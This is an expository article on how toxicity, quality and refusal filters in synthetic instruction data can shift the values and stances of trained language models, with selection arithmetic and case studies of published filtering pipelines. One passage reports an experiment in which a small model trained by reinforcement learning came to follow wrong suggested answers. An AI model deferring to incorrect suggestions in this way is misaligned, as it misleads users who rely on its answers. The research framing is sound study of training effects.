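# Filtering Classifiers in Instruction Data and the Values of Language Models

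## How instruction data is generated and filtered

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using trillions of words of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue a document but will not reliably answer a question. To make an assistant, they train the model further on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with responses. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate those responses.

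In recent open recipes, other models wrote most of the responses. Text that a model writes for training is called synthetic data, and the model that wrote it is the teacher model. Teachers produce a fair amount of poor text along with the useful material, so developers use filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide whether a candidate example stays in the training set. No team can read millions of candidates, so the filters' criteria for toxic, low-quality or evasive text help determine which answers the new model learns from.

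The instruction stage uses far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments). The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model held about 2.27 million examples. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the usual account, which is that pretraining supplies nearly all of the model's knowledge and the instruction stage mostly teaches it to follow requests and to answer in a certain style.

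### One request through the pipeline

Some requests in instruction data come from real users. WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, supplied 83,054 of the prompts in the Olmo 3 set. It might contain a request like this invented one: "My brother uses heroin and won't stop. How can he make it less dangerous?" Other requests are written by language models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA gave models a short description of a person and had them write requests as that person would.

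The developer then sends the request to a teacher. For chat and safety prompts, Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For one set of coding problems they collected up to 16 responses per prompt from another model, QwQ-32B, and kept the ones that passed automatic tests. Suppose the teacher writes four responses to the heroin question. One declines to help. One urges treatment and leaves the question of risk alone. One gets stuck and repeats a sentence forty times. The last one reads:

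"No way of using heroin is safe, and I can't tell you otherwise. If he is going to use anyway, he should not do it alone, and someone nearby should have naloxone and know how to give it." (Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose.)

A repetition rule catches the third response, and a refusal detector probably catches the first. The remaining two answers reflect different priorities. Unlike with the coding problems, no test suite can show which answer is correct, so the choice depends on some scorer instead.

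The pairs that pass the filter are used for supervised fine-tuning. Training lowers the sum of −log p(y | x) over these pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after request x. A deleted response has no term in this sum, so training doesn't directly encourage it, but doesn't penalize it either. The model may still produce such a response if pretraining or similar examples make it likely.

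A developer can also inherit someone else's filtering. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon recipe with 9.01 million SFT examples, all from 17 public datasets, with no responses regenerated. The team checked formats and lengths, and removed 4,187 examples when screening for overlap with its benchmarks. Several of the datasets already contained responses from DeepSeek, Qwen and other models, and any examples their compilers had filtered out were missing before Amazon started.

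### What comes after SFT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the textbook sequence in three steps. The first is SFT. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model that gives any response a single score. Developers then train the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Preference optimization is any training that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a math or coding problem, and the result serves as the reward.

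In practice, the order of training stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly after SFT and again after the stage based on human preferences. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, reversed the order for its largest model by training five specialist models with reinforcement learning, merging their weights, and then using SFT to repair the remaining gaps.

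Developers also filter data in later training stages, but not always in the same way. In the DPO data for Olmo 3, the developers filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, because they reasoned that a bad response is useful as a contrast. Text that would have been removed from an SFT set can therefore stay in a preference set as an example of what to avoid.

### Toxicity, quality and refusal

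Three kinds of filter are relevant to values. Toxicity filters flag abusive, hateful or unsafe content. Quality scorers rate how good an example is. Refusal detectors label responses that decline the request. Each kind comes in several technical forms, which fail in different ways.

The simplest filter is a word list or a set of text patterns. A list of phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI" detects refusals reasonably well, and anyone can read the list to see what it catches, but it matches those phrases regardless of context.

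Some filters are small classifiers trained on labeled examples. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data, around several of these filters. Its toxicity filter uses a classifier called Detoxify, which scores text on six dimensions of toxicity, and bases its decision on the highest score.

Developers first built reward models for preference optimization and now also use them as quality filters. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this use as common for synthetic data.

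The fourth form is the LLM judge, a language model with written grading criteria in its prompt. Patel and colleagues had a judge grade request–response pairs from 1 to 5 and kept those at 4 or above. The judge prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) calls for KEEP or DROP instead of a grade. A judge can use context that a word list misses, but it has its own biases. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, collects evidence that judges favor longer responses, responses from their own model family and whichever option comes first.

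These filters can remove a lot of data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which concerns agents that hand tasks to other agents, generated 4,413 examples, of which a judge passed 2,871 (65%). A second judge from another developer agreed with 91% of the overall decisions on a random sample of 100. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but it is little evidence that either judge was right, because two models can share a mistake.

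Refusals are the least settled of the three categories. A judge prompt in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals, and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes a model that is unable to answer from one that is able but declines, and its human annotators often disagreed about the categories. Developers also don't always want to remove refusals. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing unsafe or toxic outputs while including data that encourages hedging and refusals to reduce made-up answers.

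### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold for deciding which examples to keep. A toxicity classifier might give the earlier response about naloxone 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it discusses how to go on using heroin. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the example, while 0.2 would remove it. CuratorKIT, which screens source text before a teacher model writes any responses, has two thresholds by default. Text scoring below 0.1 passes, text above 0.5 fails, and an optional LLM judge decides the cases in between. For clinical, legal or social-science material, Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise raising the lower threshold to 0.2, because such text discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

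A false positive is an example that the filter removes but should have kept, and a false negative is one that it keeps but should have removed. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The pass rate is the share of candidates of a given kind that the filter keeps.

Whether a filter should remove the naloxone response depends on the developer's standard. A developer who regards harm reduction as good medical advice would call its removal a false positive, while one whose policy forbids any guidance on drug use would call its retention a false negative. A word list would flag "I can't", although the response does answer the question, and a quality scorer that favors length might rank it below the longer answer about treatment. A filter's error rate is therefore meaningful only once someone has specified what the filter should do, and people will disagree about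 that on contested subjects.

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to the same request, modeling the probability that response A beats response B as σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Any amount c(x) added to every score for request x cancels in the subtraction, so training leaves the overall level of scores for each request undetermined. This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several responses to one request, but it matters when a single cutoff is applied to a whole dataset. If a reward model scored every answer about drugs slightly below every answer about gardening, the cutoff would remove a larger share of the answers about drugs, even if the model ranked the responses to each request perfectly.

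In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much these levels matter. They took a dataset in which people had rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% by score under each of six open reward models. Then they subtracted from each score the model's average for that request, estimated on separate responses, and selected the top 30% again. This left the rankings within each request unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The new selections were worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points. On that dataset, the levels carried information about quality, so a developer can't simply subtract them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured helpfulness and did not look at which topics or opinions dropped out.

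### Pretraining text and instruction data

Developers also filter pretraining text, and researchers have run most of their tests of filter bias on it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus and then, separately, training the model for safety through SFT and reinforcement learning.

Evidence about filtering web pages applies to filtering responses only where it concerns the classifier itself. For example, a toxicity classifier that scores a harmless sentence too high in a web page will also score it too high in a response.

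People wrote most web pages, in many dialects and registers, so a biased filter on web text removes the writing of particular groups. In instruction data, a teacher model wrote most of the responses in fairly uniform prose, so a filter's bias against a dialect has less effect on them. It can still affect the requests, many of which real people typed. The teacher also limits the range of content because, as Song points out, alignment training works only on the responses that somebody sampled. If the teacher never recommends naloxone, even a lenient filter can't add that recommendation to the data.

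Deleting responses from instruction data removes demonstrations of how to behave when given a request, while deleting web pages removes facts and ways of writing from a pretraining corpus so large that other pages may make up for the loss. Refusal filtering has almost no counterpart in pretraining, since web pages don't usually decline requests.

The training stages are not fully separate. Ettinger and colleagues put some instruction data into a late phase of base-model training. Instruction data can also affect which pretraining text is selected. According to *FLUX* (2026), the quality classifier in DCLM, a well-known pipeline for pretraining text, was trained on the instruction dataset OpenHermes 2.5 and question-and-answer text from ELI5. The classifier therefore selects web pages partly for their similarity to an assistant's answers.

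### What counts as a model's values

Here, a model's values are the stances and dispositions it shows when a request calls for judgment, as measured by tests. The term need not imply beliefs or feelings. Researchers have defined it precisely in more than one way.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, work with stances. "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual question; "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" requires a judgment. They collected 550 questions of the second kind, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five responses to each from the model under study. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on topic T is the average of those probabilities:

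v(T) = [average p(support), average p(neutral), average p(oppose)]

A result of [0.2, 0.7, 0.1] on immigration would mean that the model mostly declines to take sides. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. The measure is easy to compare before and after training, so it is useful for testing a filter's effect, but only on topics where people take sides.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value more broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. The Anthropic team judged this from the response, not from claims about the model's inner nature. They applied the definition to 308,210 conversations with the company's Claude models and found 3,307 distinct values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety". The definition covers the naloxone answer, which reflects a concern for keeping someone alive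 but no position in a policy debate.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has values only if it has a latent and stable preference structure that shows across contexts. Tests of filtering rarely need to show that much, and a change in behavior on one set of questions would not establish it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures the values a model endorses on a rating scale separately from the ones its advice expresses in dialogue, because the first need not carry over to the second. A filter might therefore shift one and not the other.

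If values are defined by tests, evidence can answer three questions about the concern over filtering. First, are the filters biased, removing some viewpoints, groups or kinds of answer more readily than others of equal merit? Second, if they are, does the bias reach the trained model, or do pretraining and the later stages cancel it out? Third, does anyone check? Checking may be hard in practice, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that most projects chain together separate scripts that leave no shared record of why an example was rejected.

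## The arithmetic of selection: how pass rates change the mix of values

A filter can change the mix of stances in a dataset, even if nobody designed it to, by passing one kind of response more often than another. A short probability calculation gives the size of this change in the training data, but it doesn't show how the trained model will differ.

### The selection formula

Let g(y) be the probability that the teacher writes response y, and a(y) the probability that the filter keeps it. The kept responses then follow the distribution

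k(y) = g(y) · a(y) / Z

where Z is the overall pass rate, meaning the average of a(y) over everything the teacher writes. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, use this formula for image generators, where a second network rejects unconvincing images. It applies equally to text, as long as the filter judges each example separately.

For two kinds of response, A and B, the Z cancels:

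odds of A to B after filtering = odds before × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

Suppose a teacher answers a contested question 1,000 times and takes stance A in half of the answers and stance B in the other half. A filter passes 80% of the A answers and 60% of the B answers. The answers that pass may go through further filters with the same pass rates.

| Filters applied | A responses left | B responses left | Share taking stance A |
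| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| 2 | 320 | 180 | 64% |
| 3 | 256 | 108 | 70% |

Each filter multiplies the odds by 4/3. Only the ratio of the two pass rates affects the mix, so a harsher filter that passed 8% and 6% would also give 57/43. A filter that passed 70% of both kinds would leave the mix at 50/50, even though it removes as many examples as the first filter in the table. A developer therefore can't use the total number of removals to measure how far the mix has moved.

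The second and third rows assume that the filters act independently within each stance, so a B response that survived the first filter is no more likely to survive the second than any other B response. This assumption often fails because real filters respond to the same features. If the second filter rejects only responses that the first has already removed, the mix stays at 57/43. The mix can also shift further than in the table. If both filters reject the same fifth of the A responses but different B responses, 80% of A and 20% of B survive, and stance A makes up 80% of the data. The pass rates alone allow any share of A from 50% to 80% after two filters, so a developer has to measure the combined effect on the whole chain.

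SFT pulls the model toward this filtered mix. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats training on filtered data as minimizing a cross-entropy loss whose target is proportional to the source distribution times the reward. If the reward is 1 for a kept example and 0 for a removed one, that target is k(y). After one filter, a model that fitted the data perfectly would take stance A 57% of the time.

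### Picking the best of several responses

Some pipelines have no pass mark and instead sample several responses to each request and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a request has two candidates, one of stance A and one of stance B. Their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and A responses score 0.5 higher on average. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the A response is kept with probability Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the B response is still kept more than a third of the time, the tilt toward A would be hard to spot by reading a few of the selected responses.

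In practice the candidates are random draws from the teacher. With two draws, both have the same stance half of the time and choosing between them doesn't change the mix, so stance A ends up with 57% of the data. With the same half-point advantage, its share rises to about 67% with eight draws and 74% with 32, because the highest of many scores lies further out in the tail, where A responses are more overrepresented.

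The effect is much larger if the scorer is consistent. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with two equally likely answers and a scorer that always ranks one above the other. The lower-ranked answer is selected only if all n draws produce it, so the other is selected with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 94% for n = 4. A small but reliable preference can thus change the mix of answers more than a larger one that varies a lot from response to response.

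### How a filter removes traits it was not aimed at

The pass rates of 80% and 60% could come from a filter that has no information about stance. Suppose that 40% of A responses and 80% of B responses contain a hedge such as "I can't say for certain". A refusal detector misclassifies half of the hedged responses as refusals and passes everything else, so it removes 20% of the A responses and 40% of the B responses. It removes the same share of hedged responses from each stance, but it still moves the mix from 50/50 to 57/43.

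Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule, which they borrow from evolutionary biology. George Price published an equation in 1970 for how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. If s(y) measures how much of some trait a response has, then for a filter the equation becomes

change in the average of s = Cov(a, s) / Z

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait pass more often, whatever the reason. In the hedging example, let s be 1 for stance B and 0 for stance A. The covariance is −0.05 and Z is 0.7, so the share of stance B changes by −0.05/0.7, a fall of about 7 percentage points.

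Their own experiments used reinforcement learning, not SFT. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in the prompt and a reward that depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 50% of the time, one run in three produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and at 90%, two runs in three did. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, wrong ones had almost no influence by the end of training. The equation closely accounted for the measured changes, but it doesn't predict them in advance, and runs with the same settings had very different results.

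A filter can also change the mix of topics by accident. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) generated new instructions with a model and scored each one by the lowest reward-model score among several responses to it. When they applied one threshold to the whole dataset, the mix of topics shifted because the distribution of scores differed between topics. They switched to generating 32 instructions from each prompt and keeping the best one, so that each instruction was compared only with others from the same topic category. They used the data for preference optimization, but the problem would be the same in an SFT set. Their method preserves the mix of topics but doesn't control which kinds of instruction are selected within each topic.

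Topic and stance can also be linked. In the earlier heroin example, a toxicity classifier that reacts to any mention of continued use would lower the share of harm-reduction advice, even if it had no representation of harm reduction, because answers that only urge treatment can avoid mentioning continued use. Similarly, a classifier biased against a dialect in the requests would also lower the share of topics that the dialect's speakers ask about more than others do.

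### What the teacher never wrote

In the formula, k(y) is zero wherever g(y) is zero, so a filter can't add responses the teacher never wrote. It can raise the share of a rare response, but only up to a limit. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show that keeping one of K candidates multiplies the probability of any response by less than K. If the teacher recommends naloxone in 1% of its answers, and a scorer picks such an answer whenever one appears among four candidates, then 3.9% of the selected answers will recommend naloxone.

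A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the number of samples usually limits how far a filter can promote a stance. Filters are therefore better at removing a stance than at promoting one. A single strict filter can cut a stance from 10% of the data to zero, but raising it from 1% to 10% takes at least ten candidates per request.

### When the filtered model becomes the teacher

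If the next model reproduces the filtered mix exactly, and a developer then uses it as a teacher with the same filter, the filter multiplies the odds by 4/3 again. Three generations with one filter each give the same 70/30 split as three filters in a row. After ten generations, stance A would make up 95% of the data.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a person or a reward model repeatedly picks one of K candidates and each new model trains only on the winners, the model in the limit produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce. They also tested this loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and frogs. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier labeled with the most confidence. This rule didn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier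 was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more and more uneven. When they trained on two parts real images to one part selected ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* for a loop in which users' tastes also drift toward what the model shows them. Without outside data, an item with a large enough initial advantage eventually takes all of the probability, but with enough outside data in every round, the system settles at the same stable mix wherever it started. In the 80/60 example, if half of each generation's training set is fresh data with a 50/50 split, stance A levels off at about 57%.

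A lenient filter doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a verifier accepts data points close enough to its own, possibly mistaken, predictions. Filtering can improve the model at first, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's estimate, errors included. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not what it converges to. The proof covers linear regression, and the experiments on image and text models are small, so the result may not fully carry over to assistants.

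Drift comes from the learner's built-in biases as well as from the filter. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes how repeated self-training amplifies these biases, and *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) finds that a loop with a filter converges to a mixture of the learner's prior and the filter's bias.

These long-run results don't reliably predict the mix for any particular assistant, because developers change teachers and filters between generations and usually start again from a pretrained model, which interrupts the compounding. Two or three rounds with similar filters seem more realistic than ten. With the figures above, two rounds give a mix of 64/36 and three give 70/30.

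### Whether a model learns in proportion

These calculations describe the data, and a model trained on a 57/43 mix won't necessarily take stance A 57% of the time. Pretraining may already favor one stance so strongly that the instruction data has little effect, and a model can keep a trait even after every example of it is removed if other data supports it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerated an imbalance of opinions in their training data when they answered directly, but roughly matched it when they reasoned first. A developer can also set a model to always output its most probable word. If the choice of stance depends on a single word, a model that has learned 57/43 odds will then take stance A every time.

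### Filters that remove very little

The most serious objection to this argument is that a filter that removes 1% of the examples can hardly change the mix, and this is correct for the dataset as a whole. Verine and colleagues prove that if at least 1/K of the examples pass, no outcome's share can grow more than K-fold. For a filter that removes 1%, K is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A stance that starts at 50% can therefore rise to at most 50.5%, which happens if every removed example came from the other side. More generally, a filter that removes a fraction r of the data can't change the share of anything by more than r.

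The bound loosens quickly as the removal rate rises. The judge in *From Procedures to Permissions* rejected 35% of its candidates, which could in principle have moved a 50% share to 77%. Keeping the best of four responses removes 75%, which could in principle move a stance from 50% to 100%. Actual shifts will usually be smaller, because they reach the bound only if all removals fall on one side. The 80/60 filter removes 30% of the data, so the share could rise to 71%, but it rises only to 57%.

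Even at 1%, the objection is incomplete, because the removals can be concentrated in one kind of request. Most instruction data covers subjects such as code, mathematics and formatting, where stances hardly come up. Suppose that 5% of a dataset deals with contested questions, split evenly between stances A and B, and that a toxicity filter removes 1% of the dataset, all of it B responses to those questions. B responses then fall from 2.5% to 1.5% of the original dataset, and A's share of the contested material rises from 50% to 62.5%. The bound still holds, but for contested questions it has to be calculated with their 20% removal rate, not the 1% rate for the whole dataset. A behavior that appears in less than 1% of the examples could disappear altogether. A low overall removal rate is therefore reassuring only if the removals are spread widely, and a developer needs the rate for each kind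 of request to rule out a large effect.

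## What developers report about their own filters

The developers of Olmo 3 published removal rates for each of their datasets. This is close to a breakdown by kind of request, which would rule out a large effect from filtering. Other teams name their filters without giving counts, or give counts without explaining what was removed. These reports are good evidence of the rules a team wrote and the reasons it gave, but weaker evidence of what the rules did, because the teams are describing their own work and usually don't compare models trained with and without a particular filter.

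A developer who writes a rule against nationalist content has openly decided what the model should not promote. A developer who keeps only fluent and detailed answers makes no such decision, but the rule can still favor a stance if answers that take that stance tend to be more detailed.

### The rules for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues list six heuristic filters for the reasoning model's SFT data. They remove examples with:

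- non-commercial or unclear licenses
- incomplete reasoning chains
- errors that a program can check, such as code that fails its tests
- mentions of other model developers or of cutoff dates
- excessive repetition
- too many Chinese characters, or Chinese political values in the reasoning chain

The appendix gives thresholds for some of these rules and links to scripts. A response fails the repetition check if it contains the same sentence or paragraph at least ten times, or the same phrase at least fifty times. It fails the language check, which is meant to keep the model reasoning in English, if Chinese characters make up 5% or more of the text. The rule about other developers is there because a model that imitates another model's responses can also learn to give that model's name and cutoff date as its own.

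The team also sorted requests by topic using an OpenAI taxonomy. It removed or reduced WildChat topics that it considered irrelevant to the model, such as requests to generate images and excess simple greetings. The safety prompts and the procedure for removing benchmark questions came from Tülu 3, the institute's 2024 post-training recipe.

To judge the effect of this filtering, the team wrote an internal benchmark by hand and used it to "vibe test" the model, meaning they informally checked how its answers come across. Such a check will reveal if a model introduces itself as DeepSeek, but it is unlikely to detect that a model now takes a particular stance 57% of the time instead of 50%, because that would require many samples per question and a way to classify them.

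The team tested its choice of datasets more formally by training models on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 examples from each category, then comparing their benchmark scores. Adding the safety data, for instance, raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. The benchmarks measured mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, so even this comparison provides little evidence about values.

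### Where the removals fell

Ettinger and colleagues write that each phase of filtering removed 0–1% of most of the data. Their statistics contain large exceptions, the biggest in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. The team kept 36,417 of 74,997 new WildChat examples. A step labeled "domain filtering" removed 48% of the original 74,997. The same step removed 15% of an older WildChat subset and nothing from the mathematics and code datasets. The largest of those mathematics and code datasets lost about 3% to a separate check for truncated or empty answers.

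For chat data, the appendix describes domain filtering as removing prompts or responses that WildChat's metadata marks as unsafe. The statistics don't list topic filtering separately, so some of the 48% removed may be image requests and greetings. If the safety tags account for most of the 48%, a toxicity filter removed close to half of the new conversations. The tags came with the dataset, so the Olmo team would also have relied on someone else's judgment of what is unsafe.

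The two WildChat subsets lost about 44,000 examples at this step, only roughly 1.5% of the three million examples in the statistics. But ordinary users' questions about drugs, politics or family conflict are more likely to be in WildChat than in a set of coding problems. By the bound given earlier, removing 48% of a dataset could raise a stance's share of it from 50% to as much as 96%. The real shift is probably far smaller, since nothing suggests that the removed examples were all on one side of any question.

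When a filter removes a conversation because of the request, the model loses any demonstration of how to respond to that request, whether by refusing or helping. Requests like the earlier one about heroin could easily carry an unsafe tag. The smaller model's SFT set does include 89,642 examples from three safety datasets, more than it has from WildChat. The model therefore probably learned to handle sensitive requests mainly from prompts collected for safety training, and less from people who wanted help with a problem.

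Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, the team filtered the data again. This round targeted responses that gave another model's identity and prompts that the team considered irrelevant, and it removed 14,552 examples, or 0.6% of the set. WildChat made up under 4% of the data but 47% of the removals. It lost 8% of its examples, and CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, lost 7%. The largest mathematics set, with 752,997 examples, lost none. The overall rate doesn't show this unevenness, which isn't suspicious, since mathematics datasets rarely contain irrelevant prompts such as requests for pictures.

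The published figures for Aya, a multilingual dataset, are also inconsistent. According to the statistics, the Chinese-character filter removed 5.6% of its examples, or about 5,500, but the dataset shrank by only 0.3%, from 98,863 examples to 98,598. Either the team put most of the removed examples back or one of the figures is wrong. The discrepancy matters a little for values because a rule against Chinese characters also removes Chinese speakers' requests and the answers to them, which the team would have expected to find in a multilingual dataset.

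### Political content from the teacher

The rule against Chinese political values is the most explicit value judgment on the Olmo list. It probably exists because the main teachers, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, come from Chinese companies. A developer in Seattle would not want its model to repeat positions that a Chinese developer had trained into the teacher.

It is unclear how the team detected these values. The appendix names a script that finds Chinese characters by searching for a range of character codes, but it gives no script or other method for detecting political values. A character search can't detect them, because a reasoning chain in English can express any political position. The statistics also have no separate count for this rule.

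The missing definition matters because the phrase could be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban protests outside hospitals, and the teacher's reasoning gives heavy weight to social stability. A narrow rule, aimed at party slogans and official positions on Taiwan, would keep this example. A broad rule might remove it, along with other reasoning that puts public order or collective welfare ahead of individual liberty. People in many countries hold such views, and the broad rule would leave fewer defenses of them in the filtered data.

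The list has no equivalent rule for American or any other political values. The omission is defensible if the team saw the problem only in responses from Chinese teacher models, and a team can remove one known slant without promising neutrality. But choosing which slant to remove is still a value judgment.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a similar problem and gives more detail about the filtering method. In internal audits of its synthetic data, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning and answers that implicitly aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed everything that matched a set of keyword and text-pattern filters, with patterns such as "our nation/party [...]" and "our values". NVIDIA doesn't name these teachers or say how many examples it removed. The teachers for general chat were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and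 two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

This is a sensible order of work, since NVIDIA looked at the data, found a specific fault and wrote a rule for it. The weakness is in the rule. A teacher that speaks for a government will often write "our nation", but so will many other texts. If NVIDIA applied the published patterns without exceptions, they would also remove:

- a company's mission statement with a heading "Our values"
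- advice to a couple who disagree about "our values" in raising children
- a campaign speech that the user asked for
- a history answer that quotes a nationalist speech in order to criticize it

Only the speech is arguably nationalist, and the user asked for that point of view. The pattern would also match an American answer about "our nation's founders", so the rule as written treats countries alike. Its effect may still differ between countries, since official language in some of them uses the first person plural more often.

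The patterns also miss answers that promote a national position without the word "our", such as one that calls one side's territorial claim indisputable. NVIDIA's auditors were worried about *implicit* alignment, but a keyword filter can detect only explicit wording. The filtered data could therefore contain fewer slogans but be just as slanted. English patterns would also miss the same phrases in other languages. NVIDIA translated English training data into French, Spanish, Italian, German and Japanese, so whether the filter removed these phrases from the translated data depends on whether NVIDIA filtered before translating.

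Whether the false positives matter depends on how many there are. NVIDIA trained on more than 18 million samples, so a pattern that matched one in a thousand would remove about 18,000. Reading a few hundred of the matches would show what share were nationalist. NVIDIA may well have done this, but it did not publish the share.

### Unsafe and harmful content

NVIDIA is open about the purpose of filtering its safety data. The company collected unsafe prompts and gave the teacher additional instructions to elicit suitable refusals. For prompts about self-harm, these instructions encouraged the teacher to mention suicide prevention helplines. NVIDIA then filtered the responses with a content-safety classifier. In its multilingual data, it removed examples in which the translating model said that it couldn't translate the text. NVIDIA wanted refusals in the safety data but not in the translations,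 so no single pass rate for refusals describes the whole pipeline.

The Chinese company StepFun is much less specific. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a rule-based filter for low-quality data with "degenerate patterns", such as infinite repetition, harmful content and personal information. Listing harmful content as a kind of low quality makes a value judgment look like a technical one. Almost everyone would agree about infinite repetition, but "harmful content" has no agreed meaning. StepFun doesn't define it or publish the rules, and gives only the size of the final dataset, 871,000 samples. The rules might cover just instructions for violence and sexual abuse, or they might also cover harm reduction, criticism of a government and frank answers about sex.

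By contrast, the toxicity filter in CuratorKIT, the open-source library described earlier, uses a named classifier and default cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5. Anyone can run a sentence through it and see whether it passes, which isn't possible with a phrase like "harmful content". The cutoffs alone don't show why a text scoring 0.5 is too toxic for training, and a developer who accepts them without testing has adopted someone else's standard.

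Google's account of Gemma 4 falls between these. The company lists the categories it removed and mentions adding hedging and refusals. The second detail is important because the removals alone wouldn't show in which direction it wanted to change the model.

Some of the clearest public descriptions of harmfulness filters concern pretraining. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes scoring each document in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold. It tuned the threshold to balance safety against usefulness, and tested the effect on both harmful and harmless capabilities. The researchers acknowledge that some information has both harmful and legitimate uses. The experiment concerned what a model knows, so it is not evidence about which responses Anthropic keeps in its instruction data.

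### Values implied by technical rules

A filter can also shape a model's values when none of its criteria mention safety or politics. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models whose training examples were graded by another developer's model. The team sent prompts to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a reasoning chain and an answer for most of them. The same model then graded the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The team kept only examples that scored 5 on every criterion.

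Pass rates were high for a standard that sounds so strict. Of 30,000 prompts from one chat dataset, between 74% and 85% survived all stages of filtering, depending on how much reasoning the team had asked for. The judge therefore gave full marks to at least 74% of the chat answers it had written itself. In one mathematics dataset, the range was 54% to 72%. If the judge prefers its own style, the filter would be lenient toward that model's habits, and a judge is unlikely to detect an assumption it shares with the writer. Such a preference wouldn't favor one teacher over another, because one model wrote nearly all the candidates.

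None of the five criteria refers to a value, but two could still favor some values over others. A short, firm answer to a moral question may score lower on detail than a longer answer that surveys several positions, and "overall quality" can include anything the judge prefers. The team knew about length bias. For preference optimization, it told the judge not to penalize differences in reasoning length and excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. But the SFT filter included detail as a criterion.

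LLM-jp-4's developers aim for what they call sovereign AI, meaning that a country can build models to meet its own linguistic and social needs. Yet an American company's model wrote and graded most of the answers. It also wrote new answers for ichikara-instruction, a Japanese dataset whose original answers were written by people. The developers used this model because licensing had narrowed their choice before anyone compared the candidates' judgment. They use only models with open-source licenses, and they excluded OpenAI's proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama because of their terms of use.

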